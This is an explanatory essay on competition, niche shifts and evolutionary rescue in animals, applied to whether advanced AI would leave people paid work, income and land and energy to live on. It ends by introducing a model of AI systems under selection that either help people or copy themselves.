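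The test depends heavily on the populations used for comparison. Among Lack's finches, the average beaks of small ground finches on eight of ten shared islands fell within the range on the island where they lived alone, which suggests sorting. For medium ground finches, the averages on all ten shared islands fell outside the range on Daphne, where they lived alone, which suggests new forms. But Daphne's medium ground finches are unusually small, and a wider set of solitary populations might have included some of the supposedly new beaks.

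The spadefoots didn't fit Rice and Pfennig's expectations either. Species that already have two forms should be able to diverge by sorting, but the measurements gave no evidence that the spadefoots had. Rice and Pfennig suggest that plasticity had separated the species so quickly that sorting was unnecessary. Their explanation fits the tank experiments, but they proposed it after the prediction had failed, so it still needs testing in other species.

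Plasticity can also let a population change its diet without passing through intermediate forms that do badly. Where specialists already use both the shrimp and the detritus, a tadpole with a half-sized jaw may be poor at eating either. A population evolving gradually from carnivore to omnivore would have to pass through such tadpoles, and selection would act against them. If each tadpole can develop into either form, the population can skip this stage.

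### Mammals that became more nocturnal

Animals can also share a place by being active at different times of day. Gaynor, Hojnowski and colleagues, in *The influence of human disturbance on wildlife nocturnality* (2018), combined 76 studies from six continents, covering 62 mammal species that weigh more than a kilogram. On average, the share of activity that took place at night was 1.36 times as high where people disturbed the animals more as where they disturbed them less (95 per cent confidence interval 1.23 to 1.51). At that ratio, an animal that had been equally active by day and by night would shift to 68 per cent of its activity at night. The share increased in 83 per cent of the 141 comparisons.

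This is a niche shift, but the animals are mainly avoiding danger, not responding to competition for food. A coyote may wait until hikers have gone home, for example, even though they don't take its food. Gaynor and colleagues name fear as the main cause, partly because animals responded about as strongly to harmless activities such as hiking as to hunting. They did not test the effect of fear separately, and in some places livestock, crops or food waste may have drawn animals towards people at night.

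The shift can still change who competes with whom. In one population of brown bears, adult males usually keep females away from the best food. Human visitors caused the males to change when they were active, which gave the females more chance to feed by day.

It is less clear how well the animals do at night. Mammals adapted to daylight may find less food, navigate poorly or meet more nocturnal predators. Very few of the studies measured whether the change affected survival or breeding, so the figure of 1.36 shows only how much mammals adjusted their hours.

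### What flexibility cannot do

An animal can make a flexible shift only with abilities it already has. The bluegill could move into open water because it could already catch zooplankton, and a New Mexico tadpole can live on detritus because every tadpole starts out doing so. If a competitor takes the only food a species can handle, the species cannot switch to another, however flexible its behaviour.

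The alternative is also often worse, which is why the animal wasn't using it before. The bluegill's smaller prey would probably support fewer or smaller fish than the prey among the plants. This drop in carrying capacity can cancel the benefit of competing less, as in the first section's worked example.

Flexibility may also delay evolution. Suppose bluegill lose 20 per cent of their growth to competition with green sunfish if they stay among the plants, but only 8 per cent if they move to open water. If only some bluegill had an inherited tendency to move, selection would strongly favour that tendency. But if all of them can learn to move, they all lose 8 per cent, and an inherited preference for open water gives a fish almost no advantage.

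Once the bluegill are in open water, though, selection may begin to favour slimmer bodies or better ways of catching zooplankton, neither of which would have helped much among the plants. So the move can weaken selection on where the fish live while strengthening selection on how well they live there. Which effect matters more probably depends on how long the competitor stays. If green sunfish come and go, a bluegill does best if it can still feed in both places, but if they never leave, a body suited to open water becomes more valuable.

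## When competitors diverge, and whether they do so in time

Unlike the bluegill, some species can't switch to another food and have to evolve the ability to use one. They can fail in two ways. Selection may not favour diverging from the competitor at all, or it may favour divergence but act too slowly to save the population. Biologists study these failures mostly with mathematical models, because populations that fail leave little evidence.

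### How far apart is far enough

In 1967 the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins showed how to calculate competition from diet. They lined up the food by some property, such as seed size, and drew each species' diet as a bell curve along the line. If both diets are equally broad, the competition coefficient is:

a = exp(−d²/4w²)

Here d is the distance between the two species' preferred foods, and w is the breadth of each diet, measured as the standard deviation of its bell curve. The term "exp" means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The formula calculates overlap the same way as for the sticklebacks, but across every seed size instead of the two habitats.

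For example, if a finch prefers 6-millimetre seeds and has a diet breadth of 2 millimetres, a rival that prefers 8-millimetre seeds is one diet breadth away, which gives a coefficient of 0.78. The coefficient falls to 0.37 for a rival that prefers 10-millimetre seeds and to 0.11 for one that prefers 12-millimetre seeds. These figures assume that both birds eat about the same amount.

The coefficient falls slowly at first. A difference of half a diet breadth lowers it only from 1 to 0.94, while going from one breadth to one and a half lowers it from 0.78 to 0.57. Species that start out nearly identical gain little from diverging slightly, so selection for it is weak. This is one reason it may have mattered that the second group of sticklebacks to enter the Canadian lakes already differed somewhat from the first.

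### When species move apart or together

A species that moves away from a competitor may also move towards scarcer food. *Competition and the Effect of Spatial Resource Heterogeneity on Evolutionary Diversification* (Day 2000) models the number of animals a habitat can support as another bell curve, highest where food is most plentiful. If most of the population feeds at the peak, a few individuals that move off it do better than the rest only if competition falls faster than the food supply. One diet breadth away, competition from the animals at the peak has 78 per cent of its full strength. Individuals that move there do better if the food can support 90 per cent as many animals as at the peak, but not if it can support only 60 per cent.

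With curves of this shape, the spread of the food must exceed about 1.4 times the breadth of each diet. Day's model describes individuals of a single species, but he found the same condition that earlier models had given for character displacement.

He then split the food between two patches, much as a lake has different prey in open water and in the weeds. In the model, this favoured divergence only if most animals stayed where they were born. For a population whose growth rate is 0.5 per generation, the threshold was a quarter of the animals moving between patches in each generation. Above that, the split made divergence less likely, presumably because specialists' offspring kept ending up in the wrong patch.

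Models that include genetics add further conditions. In *Ecological Character Displacement*, Slatkin (1980) studied when the average traits of two competitors converge or diverge, and Mark Taper and Ted Case developed genetic models of the same process in 1985. Gotelli and Bossert (1991) point out that the results of such models depend on how much individuals vary, whether some resources are unused, and whether the two species use resources symmetrically. Variation matters because, under the breeder's equation, a population can evolve only if its members differ in ways that their offspring inherit.

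Divergence also requires trade-offs. If a beak that could crack large seeds were just as good at picking up tiny ones, birds with it would eat both, and a species without it would have no food to itself.

In 1986 Peter Abrams analysed models that included the food as well as the animals eating it, and found that divergence was only one possible result. As Germain and colleagues explain, competition can also make species more alike or make both evolve in the same direction. For instance, if two finches use up the small seeds on an island, both may evolve larger beaks.

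Convergence is most likely when species need the same resources and can't substitute one for another. A plant short of nitrogen can't make up for it with extra light, so two plants competing in poor soil may both evolve to take up nitrogen better. As an example in animals, Germain and colleagues cite weasels, whose teeth are more alike where the species live together. They suggest that a weaker competitor sometimes does better by becoming more like the stronger one, because the stronger one is well suited to the local food.

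In 2019 Mark McPeek argued that competing species might coexist by converging until they were ecologically equivalent, so that neither had an advantage. Pásztor, Barabás and Meszéna, in *Competitive exclusion and evolution*, reply that convergence almost never produces such species. Species with identical diets would also have to be exactly equal in fitness, and there is no general reason for two species with similar beaks to match in everything else that affects survival and breeding.

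### Growing less alike and growing more equal

A weaker species can still gain from becoming a better competitor, as long as its diet differs somewhat from its rival's. In the first section's example, the weaker species could save itself by reducing the overlap from 0.9 to below 0.8. It could instead keep its diet and become better at living on it. If its ceiling rose from 80 to 95, against its rival's 100, the rival would settle at about 76 and the weaker species at about 26, even with the overlap still at 0.9.

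Germain and colleagues expect that, through character displacement, competitors that have evolved together will overlap less in their use of resources and be more evenly matched than those that have not. In some cases only one of these changes may happen, and it may be enough for the competitors to coexist.

Pastore, Barabás and colleagues (2021) are less optimistic in *The evolution of niche overlap and competitive differences*, because the two changes can work against each other. In their model, one trait determines both what a species eats and how well it grows. A species that evolves away from its competitor reduces the overlap, but also moves away from the trait value at which it grows best.

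The table applies their formulas to an invented case. Two species would be equally fit at the best position, but one already holds it and stays there while the other moves away. Distances are in standard deviations of the trait within a species. The moving species survives if its disadvantage (the other species' fitness divided by its own) is smaller than the largest that the overlap allows.

| Distance from the best position | Largest disadvantage it can survive | Disadvantage in a broad environment | Disadvantage in a narrow environment |
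|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.42 | 3.00 | cannot live there |
| 4.5 | 4.75 | 6.40 | cannot live there |

In the broad environment, where growth falls off gently, the moving species can coexist with its rival at distances of 1, 2 and 4. At 4.5 it can't, because its poor growth outweighs the reduced competition. In the narrow environment it dies out at every distance, so evolving away from its rival can't save it.

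Pastore and colleagues let both species evolve and ran the model with many combinations of starting traits, growth rates and environments. Broad environments usually led to less overlap and coexistence. In narrow ones, the species often converged and one was lost. One species also usually excluded the other when overlap and the difference in fitness both changed a lot. They concluded that "evolution is often a destructive force for coexistence". However, the model has only one trait, and they acknowledge that species with several independent traits might have more ways to separate.

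They also compared the model with four experiments. The niches of competing strains of *E. coli* came to overlap less, while the differences in their competitive strength changed unpredictably. Two species of duckweed, a tiny floating plant, overlapped as much as before, but the weaker one became the stronger. Single-celled organisms living in pitcher plants became more evenly matched without changing their niches. A native grass became a stronger competitor against an invasive one, although none of the traits researchers measured had changed. Biologists who looked only for diverging traits would have missed most of these changes.

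Pastore and colleagues thought that evolution might be undermining coexistence in every case except *E. coli*. This interpretation is surprising for the pitcher-plant experiment, since the competitors became more evenly matched, which should make coexistence easier. None of the four experiments, as they describe them, settles whether both competitors would have lasted.

Even when competition has clearly eased, the weaker species may still die out. Germain and colleagues propose using Chesson's test of whether each species can recover from low numbers, which measures its growth rate per generation when it is rare. The population grows if the rate is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. If evolution raises the rate from 0.8 to 1.1, it has made coexistence possible. If it raises the rate from 1.1 to 1.3, the species would have persisted anyway. If it raises the rate from 0.8 to 0.95, the population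 still shrinks, but takes 45 generations instead of 10 to fall by nine-tenths. A biologist who visited in the meantime would find two species that had diverged and appeared to coexist.

Germain and colleagues mention an experiment in which bean beetles evolved to use resources differently but became no better at recovering from low numbers. They list as an open question how often character displacement saves a species that would otherwise disappear.

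### The race between decline and adaptation

The 45 generations matter because the species may keep evolving during that time. Biologists call it evolutionary rescue when adaptation returns a declining population to growth before it dies out. *Evolutionary rescue in structured populations* (2014) describes this as a race between population decline and adaptive evolution.

Natural selection continues in a declining population, but it favours whichever individuals leave the most surviving offspring, even if they too fail to replace themselves. If individuals that leave 0.9 surviving offspring on average take over from those that leave 0.7, the population has adapted but is still shrinking. Once conditions are so bad that a population can't sustain itself at any density, it has to evolve higher absolute fitness to persist, not just higher fitness relative to other members of the species (Barfield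 2016).

Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt worked out the basic theory in 1995. They imagined a sudden change that leaves a population's average trait some distance from the new best value. In their model, the share of this gap that remains after each generation is:

(V + (1 − h²)P) / (V + P)

P is the variance of the trait among individuals, h² is its heritability, and V measures how gradually growth falls as the trait moves away from its best value. If V is four times P and heritability is 0.5, the share is 4.5/5, or 0.9, so the gap shrinks by a tenth per generation. If heritability is 0.25 instead, the gap shrinks by only a twentieth.

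That difference can decide whether the population survives. A population might grow by 22 per cent a generation if it were perfectly adapted, but shrink by 39 per cent in the first generation after the change. With the higher heritability, it would decline for six generations to a low of 24 per cent of its original size, and with the lower one, for 13 generations to a low of 7 per cent. At the lower heritability, a population of 1,000 animals would fall to about 70, but a population of 50 would fall to three or four, and a single bad winter could kill them all.

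*How Competition Affects Evolutionary Rescue* (Osmond and de Mazancourt, 2015) measures this danger as the time a population spends below a critical number, where chance events are likely to drive it extinct. This time is longer after a larger change and shorter for an initially larger population. It is longest for species with an intermediate tolerance of change, because very tolerant species lose few animals, while intolerant species lose many but, if any survive, adapt quickly under strong selection.

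Small populations also adapt more slowly, because they have fewer new mutations. Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez studied evolutionary rescue in 2009 by exposing yeast to salt. Osmond and de Mazancourt, who used their data, put the mutation rate for salt tolerance at about one in 10 million per cell per generation. At that rate, a culture of 10 million cells would produce such a mutation about once a generation, while a culture of 10,000 would take about a thousand generations.

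Populations of hundreds of animals have to rely mainly on the genetic variation they already have, and small populations lose it by chance. Under the usual assumptions of population genetics, a population of N breeding animals loses 1/(2N) of a standard measure of that variation each generation. With 80 animals the loss is 0.6 per cent. With 10 it is 5 per cent, which compounds to 40 per cent over ten generations. A competitor that reduces a population's numbers therefore also makes it harder for that population to escape competition by evolving. *Dispersal Enhances Abiotic Adaptation in Populations Under Interspecific Competition Compared to Isolation* adds that species facing competitors often have narrower niches, which can further limit the supply of useful mutations.

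Competition can also speed up adaptation by strengthening selection. Osmond and de Mazancourt worked out when this benefit outweighs the drop in population. In their model, a competitor that halves a population speeds up its evolution only if it more than doubles the strength of selection in the right direction. One that cuts the population by a fifth has to strengthen selection by more than a quarter. If the competitor would keep even a fully adapted population below the critical number, evolution cannot rescue that population, however fast it happens.

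Whether a competitor speeds up or slows down an evolutionary change depends on which foods it eats. On Daphne, large ground finches kept medium finches from evolving larger beaks during a drought. Small ground finches can speed up a change to larger beaks, because they compete hardest with the medium finches that have the smallest beaks. Osmond and de Mazancourt cite evidence of both effects, though nobody knows whether the faster evolution made up for the medium finches lost to competition with small ground finches.

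A 2011 experiment with algae was less encouraging. Sinéad Collins grew pairs of competing strains under raised carbon dioxide. In each pair, one strain died out partway through, and the survivor ended up less abundant than if it had started alone. Competition either slowed adaptation or had no effect on it.

Osmond and de Mazancourt suggest that native species may often be able to adapt to invading competitors, because biologists know of few extinctions caused by competition with invaders. This evidence is weak, since the native species may already have differed enough from the invader to coexist with it, or may still be in slow decline.

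### Two worked cases

How much time a weaker species has depends largely on how much weaker it is. The two cases below use the competition equations from the first section, with a maximum growth rate of 0.5 per generation and a starting overlap of 0.9. The stronger species starts at its ceiling of 100. The weaker species also starts at its ceiling, which is 80 in one case and 20 in the other.

The weaker species has a ceiling of 80 but faces competition equivalent to 90 of its own members. The excess of 10 is an eighth of its ceiling. Multiplying that fraction by the growth rate gives a decline of 0.0625, or about 6 per cent, per generation, if we ignore crowding among its own members. At that rate, the species falls from 80 to 10 in ln(8)/0.0625, or about 33, generations.

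With a ceiling of 20, the population is 70 places short, or 3.5 times its ceiling. It declines at a rate of 1.75 per generation, so it falls from 20 to 2 in ln(10)/1.75, or about 1.3, generations.

| | Ceiling of 80 | Ceiling of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap at the start | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Overlap it must get below | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Distance between preferred foods at the start | 0.65w | 0.65w |
| Distance needed | 0.94w | 2.54w |
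| Decline per generation if nothing changes | 6% | 83% |
| Time until few are left | 33 generations (80 to 10) | 1.3 generations (20 to 2) |

The less fit species has to move more than six times as far, in about a twenty-fifth of the time.

The figure of 33 generations is too high, because it leaves out crowding within the weaker species' own population of 80. If we include this crowding and hold the stronger species at 100, the weaker one falls to 10 in about nine generations. That is too fast, because 80 competitors would also reduce the stronger species. When both populations respond to each other, the fall takes between 21 and 22 generations. In the other case these corrections hardly matter, and the population is still nearly gone after little more than one generation.

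Whether the weaker species can move fast enough depends on how much its members vary and on the strength of selection, which follows from how steeply competition falls with distance. If the standard deviation of their preferred food is half a diet breadth and heritability is 0.5, the species with a ceiling of 80 gets below the necessary overlap in about 15 generations, before its numbers fall to 10. The species with a ceiling of 20 would need about 17 generations, but its numbers fall to 10 in little more than one.

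Stronger selection could not close that gap. With the same variation, the species with a ceiling of 20 has to shift its average by nearly 3.8 standard deviations. In a group of 20 animals, the most extreme individual is typically only about 1.9 standard deviations from the average. Even if every parent were that extreme, the offspring's average would shift by about 0.9 standard deviations, not much more than the medium finches' shift of 0.7 on Daphne.

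The stronger candidate for rescue, the species with a ceiling of 80, would also be at risk if heritability were 0.25 instead of 0.5. It would then need about 27 generations, though it might still survive because each step away from the competitor slows its decline.

Several other simplifications affect the cases:

- The weaker species keeps its ceiling as it changes its diet, although scarcer food would force it to move further.
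- An overlap just below 0.8 leaves room for hardly any of the weaker species. To settle at 10 animals instead of almost none, the species with a ceiling of 80 has to move to about 1.05w.
- The stronger species is abundant from the start. A few newcomers facing 80 residents would at first grow by only about 14 per cent a generation, which would give the residents more time. The large ground finches on Daphne took about two decades to become numerous.
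- The equations have no bad years and no chance deaths. Since real populations have both, a population of 10 may disappear well before the equations would predict.

### When the stronger species also moves

So far only the weaker species has changed its diet. If the stronger one moves in the opposite direction, neither has to move as far. But the stronger species is usually under less pressure to move, because it meets fewer competitors, so the species in more danger has to do most of the moving. About five generations into the case with a ceiling of 80, the stronger species has about 70 members and the weaker one about 30. Competition then pushes the weaker species away nearly three times as hard as it pushes the stronger one. At the start of the other case, it pushes the weaker species 25 times as hard.

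The stronger species may also move in the same direction as the weaker one. In Pastore and colleagues' model, each species evolves under two pressures, one away from its competitor and the other towards the position where it would grow best alone. If the best food lies on the weaker species' side, the second pressure can outweigh the first and move the stronger species that way.

If the stronger species follows the weaker one, the distance between them grows only at the difference between their speeds. In the case with a ceiling of 80, the weaker species has to move about 0.3w further away, at an average of about 0.02w per generation. This takes about 15 generations if the stronger species stays where it is, and about 30 if it follows at half the weaker species' speed. If it follows at the same speed, the overlap never falls.

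The more abundant species may even evolve faster, since it has more mutations and keeps more of its variation. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a disturbed world* describes how one competitor can drive another to extinction, which biologists call evolutionary murder, when a change such as warming affects both. Each might adapt in time if it were alone, but if one adapts sooner, it recovers first and becomes a strong enough competitor to eliminate the other.

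*Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* finds a similar effect in a model of two species that help each other grow but compete for resources when crowded. As the species that adapts first approaches its maximum population size, it takes resources from its partner. The partner then falls to its critical size sooner and has less time to produce the mutation that would have saved it.

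*Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* points out, however, that if the change in conditions kills off the stronger competitor, the species it was holding back may adapt more quickly.

The stronger species could also broaden its diet, which models with a fixed diet breadth leave out. If its members spread the same feeding effort over more kinds of food, they compete less with close neighbours and more with distant ones. If its diet becomes 1.5 times as broad, its effect on a species 0.94w away falls from 0.8 to 0.68, but its effect on a species 2.54w away rises from 0.2 to 0.29. The species with a ceiling of 20 would then start to decline again, even after moving to 2.54w away.

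Trade-offs limit how far the stronger species can follow or spread. A large ground finch's beak is good at opening woody seed cases but poorly suited to picking up tiny seeds, and a population that evolved smaller beaks would lose some of its advantage on the large seeds. A weaker species is therefore safest on food that its competitor could use only by becoming worse at what it already does. If the competitor can add the new food without becoming worse at using the old, moving to that food protects the weaker species only until the competitor adapts to it too.

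## Whether AI would leave niches that could support people

The biology suggests that if artificial intelligence (AI) can do most things better than people can, people could still live alongside it by moving into activities and resources that it doesn't contest. The bluegill made a similar shift when it left the water plants to the green sunfish. Whether this would work for people depends partly on what a niche is for a person.

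### Two kinds of human niche

A person's niche could mean the paid tasks they live by, or the land, energy and food that keep their body alive. The ecological terms apply to both meanings but describe different things in each. In the second sense, someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on about 97 watts, not counting the energy needed to grow and cook the food and heat a home.

| In ecology | If the niche is paid work | If the niche is physical resources |
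|---|---|---|
| Shared food, such as seeds | Tasks that somebody will pay for | Land, energy and food |
| Niche overlap | How far AI does the same tasks as people | How far AI uses the same land and energy |
| Competition coefficient | How many workers one AI system replaces | How many people could live on what one AI system uses |
| Competitive exclusion | No work pays enough to live on | People can't get enough to live on |
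| Niche shift | Moving to other work | Living on other land or other sources of energy |

People starve without food, as finches do without seeds, but a worker who loses every possible job may still live on savings, rent, a pension or help from others.

An argument that people could support themselves by working alongside AI therefore needs three premises. Some activities must stay free of competition from AI, and they must pay more than the subsistence threshold, the income or resources below which a person can't live. AI must also not outbid people for the land, energy and food they would buy with their wages. People with enough income from other sources need only the last premise to hold.

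### Premise 1: some work stays with people

Customers sometimes want a person to do the work. Computers have long been unbeatable at chess, but audiences still follow tournaments played by people. A reader replying to Byrnes's *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025) listed other examples, including handmade goods, rich people's entourages, jury service and notaries. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could do essentially any work people do.

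Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, doubts that such preferences would survive a big enough difference in quality. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. His argument is persuasive where the customer mainly wants a result, such as a cure. It is less persuasive for chess, where the audience wants to watch people play and a stronger machine doesn't offer that.

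Byrnes raises a different problem in his replies to readers. If people can earn money only by appealing to other people, but buy most of their goods from AI, their collective wealth will drain away. Suppose a town has $1 million and spends a tenth of its money on AI-made goods in each round of spending. After ten rounds, it has about $350,000 left. The money comes back only if the AI's owners spend it on human services, so these jobs depend on some people having another source of income.

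The law can also reserve work for people, as it does for jurors, but only while people make and enforce the laws. Physical skill is probably the least secure protection. Engineers could give a capable AI system a better robotic hand without being stopped by the kind of trade-off that limits a finch's beak. Byrnes's definition of AGI includes the ability to use remote-controlled robots skilfully after a few hours of practice.

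Comparative advantage is a more general reason to expect some work to remain. A person has a comparative advantage at a task if they give up less other output by doing it than others would. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce 100 designs or make 10 repairs, while a person can produce one design or make one repair. The AI system is better at both, but it gives up 10 designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only one.

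If a town needs 10 repairs, an AI system could make them in an hour while ten people produce 10 designs. If the people make the repairs instead, the AI system can produce 100 designs in that hour, so the town gets the same repairs and 90 more designs. *What will remain for people to do*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes the general point that once prices and wages throughout the economy had adjusted, machines would not necessarily do every task they could do better than people.

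This reasoning requires AI's time to be scarce, as it is now. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers. But the same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models, and the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year.

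People would therefore quite likely find something useful to do, but we can't infer from this what they would earn.

### Premise 2: the work pays enough to live on

In the example, a person does a tenth as many repairs in an hour as the AI system. Nobody will pay that person more for an hour's work than it costs to hire the AI system for a tenth of an hour, so the wage depends on the price of the AI system's time. The table shows what happens as that price falls, assuming that competition keeps the price of designs at what it costs AI to make them and that a day's food always costs $5.

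| Cost of an hour of AI | Most a person can earn in an hour | Designs an hour's wage buys | Days of food an hour's wage buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $20 | 10 | 4 |
| $10 | $1 | 10 | 0.2 |
| $1 | $0.10 | 10 | 0.02 |

People have a comparative advantage in repairs in every row, and their wage always buys 10 designs because designs get cheaper at the same rate as labour. But in the last row, a person has to work 50 hours to buy one day's food. The fall in wages would do no harm if AI also made food and the other things people need to stay alive cheaper at that rate.

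#### The horse objection

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok and the economist and blogger Noah Smith are among those who expect human work to keep its value. Smith stresses that computing time spent on one job can't be spent on another. Tabarrok also points out that workers have received roughly 50 to 60 per cent of national income for about 200 years, even though machines have taken over almost all the tasks that people did in 1800. Automation made goods cheaper, and people spent what they saved on other things that needed workers.

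Critics reply that horses must have had a comparative advantage over engines at something, yet Europe has about 90 per cent fewer horses than in 1890. Engines did most of the horses' work so cheaply that the remaining work couldn't pay to feed as many horses.

Tabarrok answers that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, meaning that one engine replaced about the same number of horses at any task. He argues that AI will be far better than people at some jobs and only slightly better at others. But engines weren't perfect substitutes either, because horses could cross rough ground, live on grass and recover from injuries. In the example above, the wage still falls to ten cents when AI becomes cheap enough, even though an AI system replaces 100 people at design and only 10 at repairs.

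Tabarrok's argument is stronger when he points out that people can use new tools, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. People can also own AI and spend the profits on one another's services. These differences are real, though the second helps people mainly through their ownership of AI. Tabarrok accepts that his argument isn't a proof and that comparative advantage alone doesn't guarantee a living wage.

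#### The case for falling wages

Matthew Barnett makes the pessimistic case in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He assumes that AI can replace people in every task, so that adding AI systems is like adding workers. His model is a standard formula for a country's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (both human and AI), K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land or anything else that investment can't increase. The exponents measure how much each input matters, and they add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker.

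Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If AI multiplies the labour supply by ten and nothing else changes, wages fall to 40 per cent of their previous level. If capital also grows tenfold, wages recover to 79 per cent. They don't recover fully because the amount of land stays the same. With 1,000 times the original labour and capital, wages fall to half their original level, but doubling the level of technology would restore them.

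Whether wages fall therefore depends on whether technology raises them faster than scarcity lowers them. Barnett thinks technology could keep wages from falling for many years, since AI would also do research. He expects them to fall eventually, because technology can't improve forever. Even growth of 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

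Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth often pushed wages down to subsistence but couldn't keep them below it, since people starved and labour became scarcer. If AI does the same work, human deaths no longer stop wages from falling below subsistence, and wages can drop to the cost of running the AI. Barnett guesses that there is about a one in three chance of wages below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. His model doesn't produce these odds, which partly allow for customers who prefer people and laws that protect workers.

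In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model work as tasks of varying complexity, with AI taking over ever more complex ones. If there are always enough tasks too complex for AI, wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and AI reaches it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, if automation frees workers faster than investment provides new equipment for them to use.

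#### The trilemma

Byrnes argues that economists on both sides of this question rely on sound principles that conflict when applied to AGI. One principle is that extra workers eventually find valuable things to do, so a growing population needn't lower wages. That suggests AI's time will stay expensive and people will keep well-paid niches. The other is that manufactured goods get cheaper as factories make more of them. Since AGI would run on manufactured chips and robots, its time should become very cheap. Byrnes guesses that it would cost well under $0.10 an hour, so anyone competing with it would earn too little to buy food.

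At any moment, the price of AI depends on whether entrepreneurs find new uses for it faster than factories can supply it. If the price is high, factories expand, and if it is low, businesses find new uses. Byrnes concludes that the two processes would reinforce each other, and the world economy would grow by far more than 100 per cent a year. This contradicts a third familiar principle, that economies don't grow that fast, so at least one of the three principles must be wrong.

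The trilemma is a good test of consistency, but it doesn't predict wages, and it assumes that people and AI are close substitutes. One reader suggested that a few human jobs might stay valuable while most paid too little to live on. Byrnes thinks the only remotely plausible candidates for such valuable jobs are those that appeal to human customers, which again raises the problem of where the customers would get their money.

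#### Why total wages might not fall

Restrepo also assumes that AI can do everything, but he reaches a more optimistic conclusion about wages. In his model, every kind of work takes a finite amount of computing, and the world's supply of computing grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and suggests energy production and science as examples. He calls other work supplementary, perhaps including crafts and hospitality.

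AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. If people alone produced something essential, their limited number would hold back everything else, so AI would share that work even where people had a comparative advantage in it. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because they do it for less than the computing would cost.

Wages then settle at or below the value of the computing needed to replace the worker, as in the repair example, and stop growing even as the economy continues to grow. By the estimates Restrepo uses, a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴, so workers' share of total income would fall almost to zero.

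A small share of a huge economy can still provide a decent living. In a July 2025 draft of the chapter, Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Suppose they had instead fallen from 100 to 80, and a representative 1 per cent of workers left to set up a zone without AI. The rest of the economy would lose output worth 0.8, but the zone would produce 1, as those workers did before AI. Total output would rise by 0.2, which could not happen if the market had already been using labour efficiently.

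The zone resembles an island that a competing species hasn't reached. Restrepo's result applies to workers as a whole, so some could still lose badly, particularly if engineers suddenly learned to automate their work. The zone would also need land to grow food, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if AI uses a finite resource that human workers also need. His conclusion differs from Barnett's largely because Barnett's formula includes such a resource, land.

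### Premise 3: AI leaves people enough land and energy

Barnett's essay for Epoch AI describes how competition for land could lead to hunger. Land that grows food can also hold computers and the equipment to power them, so a large enough population of AI systems could make land too expensive to farm. Suppose a hectare feeds five people who can each pay $600 a year for its crops, or $3,000 in total. If a computing company offers $10,000 a year to cover the field with solar panels, the owner earns more by accepting. As more landowners do the same, the price of food rises.

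This is close to competitive exclusion in ecology, except that people would go without food because its price is too high, rather than because competitors have already eaten it. A person might have a job that no AI system competes for and still be unable to buy food. Moving to other work reduces the overlap with AI in tasks but not in the use of land.

Data centres currently use far less energy than human bodies do. The International Energy Agency estimates that they used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and about 485 in 2025. The 2025 figure is an average of 55 gigawatts, while the world's eight billion or so people run on roughly 800 gigawatts of food energy. If data centres' electricity use kept growing at 17 per cent a year, as it did between those two years, it would reach 800 gigawatts in about 17 years.

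The comparison gives only a sense of scale. Data centres do many things besides AI, and most of their electricity comes from sources that people couldn't use as food. Their growing demand may also lead companies to build power stations that wouldn't otherwise exist. Growth figures alone therefore can't show displacement. We would also need evidence that data centres were making food, heating or land unaffordable for people who could otherwise have paid for them.

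Energy and usable land could also expand a great deal before reaching any physical limit. But that is less reassuring if Byrnes is right that expansion would continue until solar cells and factories covered the Earth's surface.

Land also differs from wild seeds because it has owners. A farmer who leases out the hectare for $10,000 can buy plenty of food as long as somebody still grows it. A government could reserve farmland, tax computing or share out the proceeds. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that wages could collapse, possibly below subsistence, while most people became much better off, because people can also live on other income, such as investments. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

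Their point about income is right, and it has no parallel among finches, which can't own assets. But only people who own investments receive this income. Someone with $100,000 invested at a 5 per cent return gets $5,000 a year without working. People without property would depend on taxation, charity or family to survive. The third premise therefore depends less on how much land and energy exist than on who controls them and whether the law continues to protect people's claims.

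### When AI depends on people

The discussion so far has treated people and AI as competitors, but people also build AI, run it and benefit from it. If AI improves medicine or farming, the world can support more people. In the competition equations, the coefficient for AI's effect on people would then be negative, and people would gain most by keeping their niche close to AI's. Ecologists call a relationship that benefits both sides mutualism.

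In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. Lo and Zhao test this idea with a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). They treat AI systems as a population under natural selection. Companies copy and retrain some systems and abandon others, so systems whose behaviour gets them copied more often become more common, whether or not anyone intended it.

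In the model, an AI system can spend part of what it earns on a service to people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or it can spend everything on copying itself. Helping people slows its growth in normal times. But systems of the same family share software and equipment, so a single failure can disable all of them at once. If people choose to repair the ones that have helped them, helping people acts as insurance against such a failure.

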